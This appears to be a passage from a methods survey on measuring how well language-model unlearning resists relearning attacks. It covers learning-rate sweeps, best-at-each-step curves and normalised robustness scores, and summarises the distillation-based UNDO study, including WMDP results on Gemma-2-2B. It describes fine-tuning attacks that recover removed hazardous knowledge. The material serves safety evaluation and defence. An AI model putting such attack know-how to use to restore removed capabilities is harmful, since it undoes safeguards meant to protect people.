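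A model that scores 20.2% on four-choice questions does worse than random guessing, so the first 4.8 points of its gain only bring it back to chance. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025), which compares two methods by dividing one gain by the other, raises any starting accuracy below 25% to 25%. Applying this rule to the main results above reduces the gain without MCU from 17.0 to 12.2 points, so the gain with MCU becomes 47% as large instead of 34%.

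Matching takes a lot of compute because every saved copy needs its own attack. When that is too much compute, it is better to compare accuracy after the attack than the gain, because accuracy after the attack measures what the attacker ends up with.

### One curve from many learning rates

A sweep over learning rates produces several curves per model, and an evaluator has to combine them before summarising anything. Suppose that a high rate recovers knowledge quickly and then damages the model, while a low rate works slowly but gets further:

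| Curve | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| High learning rate | 45% | 50% | 40% |
| Low learning rate | 27% | 45% | 60% |
| Best at each step | 45% | 50% | 60% |

The bottom row takes the highest score across runs at each step. It shows what an attacker could achieve at each budget by choosing the best learning rate for it. No single run follows this curve, which is appropriate because attackers with different budgets would choose different learning rates.

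The alternative is to pick one run and report its whole curve. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) selects the settings that reach an ordinary model's loss in the fewest steps, which suits a study that reports how much training it takes to reach that loss. But the selected run can be a poor guide to other budgets. In the example, selecting the run that reaches 40% first would choose the high rate and miss the 60% that an attacker who trains for longer could reach. Selecting by final accuracy would choose the low rate and make the model look safe against a ten-step attack.

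Some studies report only the curve's highest point. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), the attacker trains on 10% or 30% of the forget set at three learning rates. The paper reports the highest score on the remaining examples at any time in the attack, averaged over three repetitions. This score represents an attacker who tests often and keeps the best model, but it doesn't show how long recovery took.

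Taking any maximum biases the result upward by chance, so the reference and the original model need the same sweep and the same rule to keep this bias about equal across all the curves.

### Relearning curves in the distillation study

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) plotted the most complete set of relearning curves of this kind in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained small models from scratch, so for each task they could also train a reference model without the knowledge to be removed. One model had 100 million weights and learned from a billion tokens each of English and Korean, with Korean as the knowledge to remove. Its reference was trained only on the English. The other model had 300 million weights and learned arithmetic, with multiplication and division to be removed.

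Lee and colleagues trained each model on forget-set data for 500 steps and tested it every five steps. They repeated this at ten learning rates from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$, plotted all the curves, and marked the best score across the learning rates at each step with a thicker line. Each thicker line therefore took 5,000 training steps and about 1,000 tests to produce. They used the same attack on every model, including the reference.

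Their first experiment is an extreme version of matching the starting points. They trained the original model to imitate the reference's outputs on both English and Korean until the two behaved almost identically, and did the same with a new network that started from random weights. Under attack, the imitation made from the original model relearned Korean much faster than the reference, while the one made from random weights relearned it at nearly the same pace as the reference. The pattern was the same for arithmetic and at every learning rate. Since the attack and the starting behaviour were the same, the difference must come from what the original model's weights still contained.

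To make ordinary unlearning more durable, Lee and colleagues first made models unlearn either Korean or multiplication and division, using gradient difference, RMU or MaxEnt. MaxEnt trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible next tokens. The researchers then distilled each unlearned model by training a randomly initialised network to imitate it. The new networks relearned substantially more slowly than the unlearned models, and in some cases almost as slowly as the reference. This was true at the best learning rate and on average over all ten. RMU did less well on arithmetic, where unlearning had left 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division and only 62% on addition and subtraction, compared with 1.3% and 80% for MaxEnt.

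The Korean experiment also shows why the gain would have been a bad summary. The original model's loss on Korean was 3.5. MaxEnt raised it to 12.4, about the level of guessing evenly among the 256,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary, and gradient difference raised it to 35.1. An attack could therefore lower the loss of the gradient-difference model by more than 22 without teaching it any Korean.

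Distilling into a new network costs about as much as pretraining, so Lee and colleagues tested a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights $\theta$ partially and then repairs the model by distillation:

$$\theta'=(1-\alpha)\,\theta+\alpha\beta\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to erase. To compare different values of $\alpha$, they normalised performance under attack:

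$$\text{robustness}=\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{reference}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

A score of 0 means UNDO added nothing to ordinary unlearning, and a score of 1 means it matched the reference. The lower anchor is the unlearned model, whereas $N(t)$ uses the original model, so the score measures improvement over one method rather than the share of knowledge that came back. The score would become unstable if ordinary unlearning were already nearly as robust as the reference. Over five seeds, median robustness and compute both rose with $\alpha$. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the reference's robustness with 60% to 80% of the compute of retraining.

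Lee and colleagues compared UNDO with other methods at fixed budgets of 0, 40 and 500 steps instead of using the area under the relearning curve. Gradient difference and MaxEnt looked good at 0 steps but deteriorated quickly. RepNoise and sharpness-aware unlearning also lost much of their effect by 500 steps, while UNDO held up at both 40 and 500. Three budgets are enough here because readers can easily follow the ranking and see how each method changes from one budget to the next.

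These results come from small models and from broad abilities that are easy to separate from the rest of the training data. The sweep varied only the learning rate, with a single warm-up step, so a different schedule might have recovered more. On WMDP, Lee and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B with seven kinds of attack, each at several learning rates, on four seeds, and reported the best attack for each method. UNDO slowed relearning in biology and computer security, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 4.88%, and other methods achieved a similar balance between robustness and usefulness. Lee and colleagues had to limit $\alpha$ to 0.25. At 0.6, the value they had used to compare methods on Korean and arithmetic, Gemma's MMLU accuracy stayed at 25% even after distillation. They think that more distillation would help, since they were limited to 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of Gemma's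 pretraining data.
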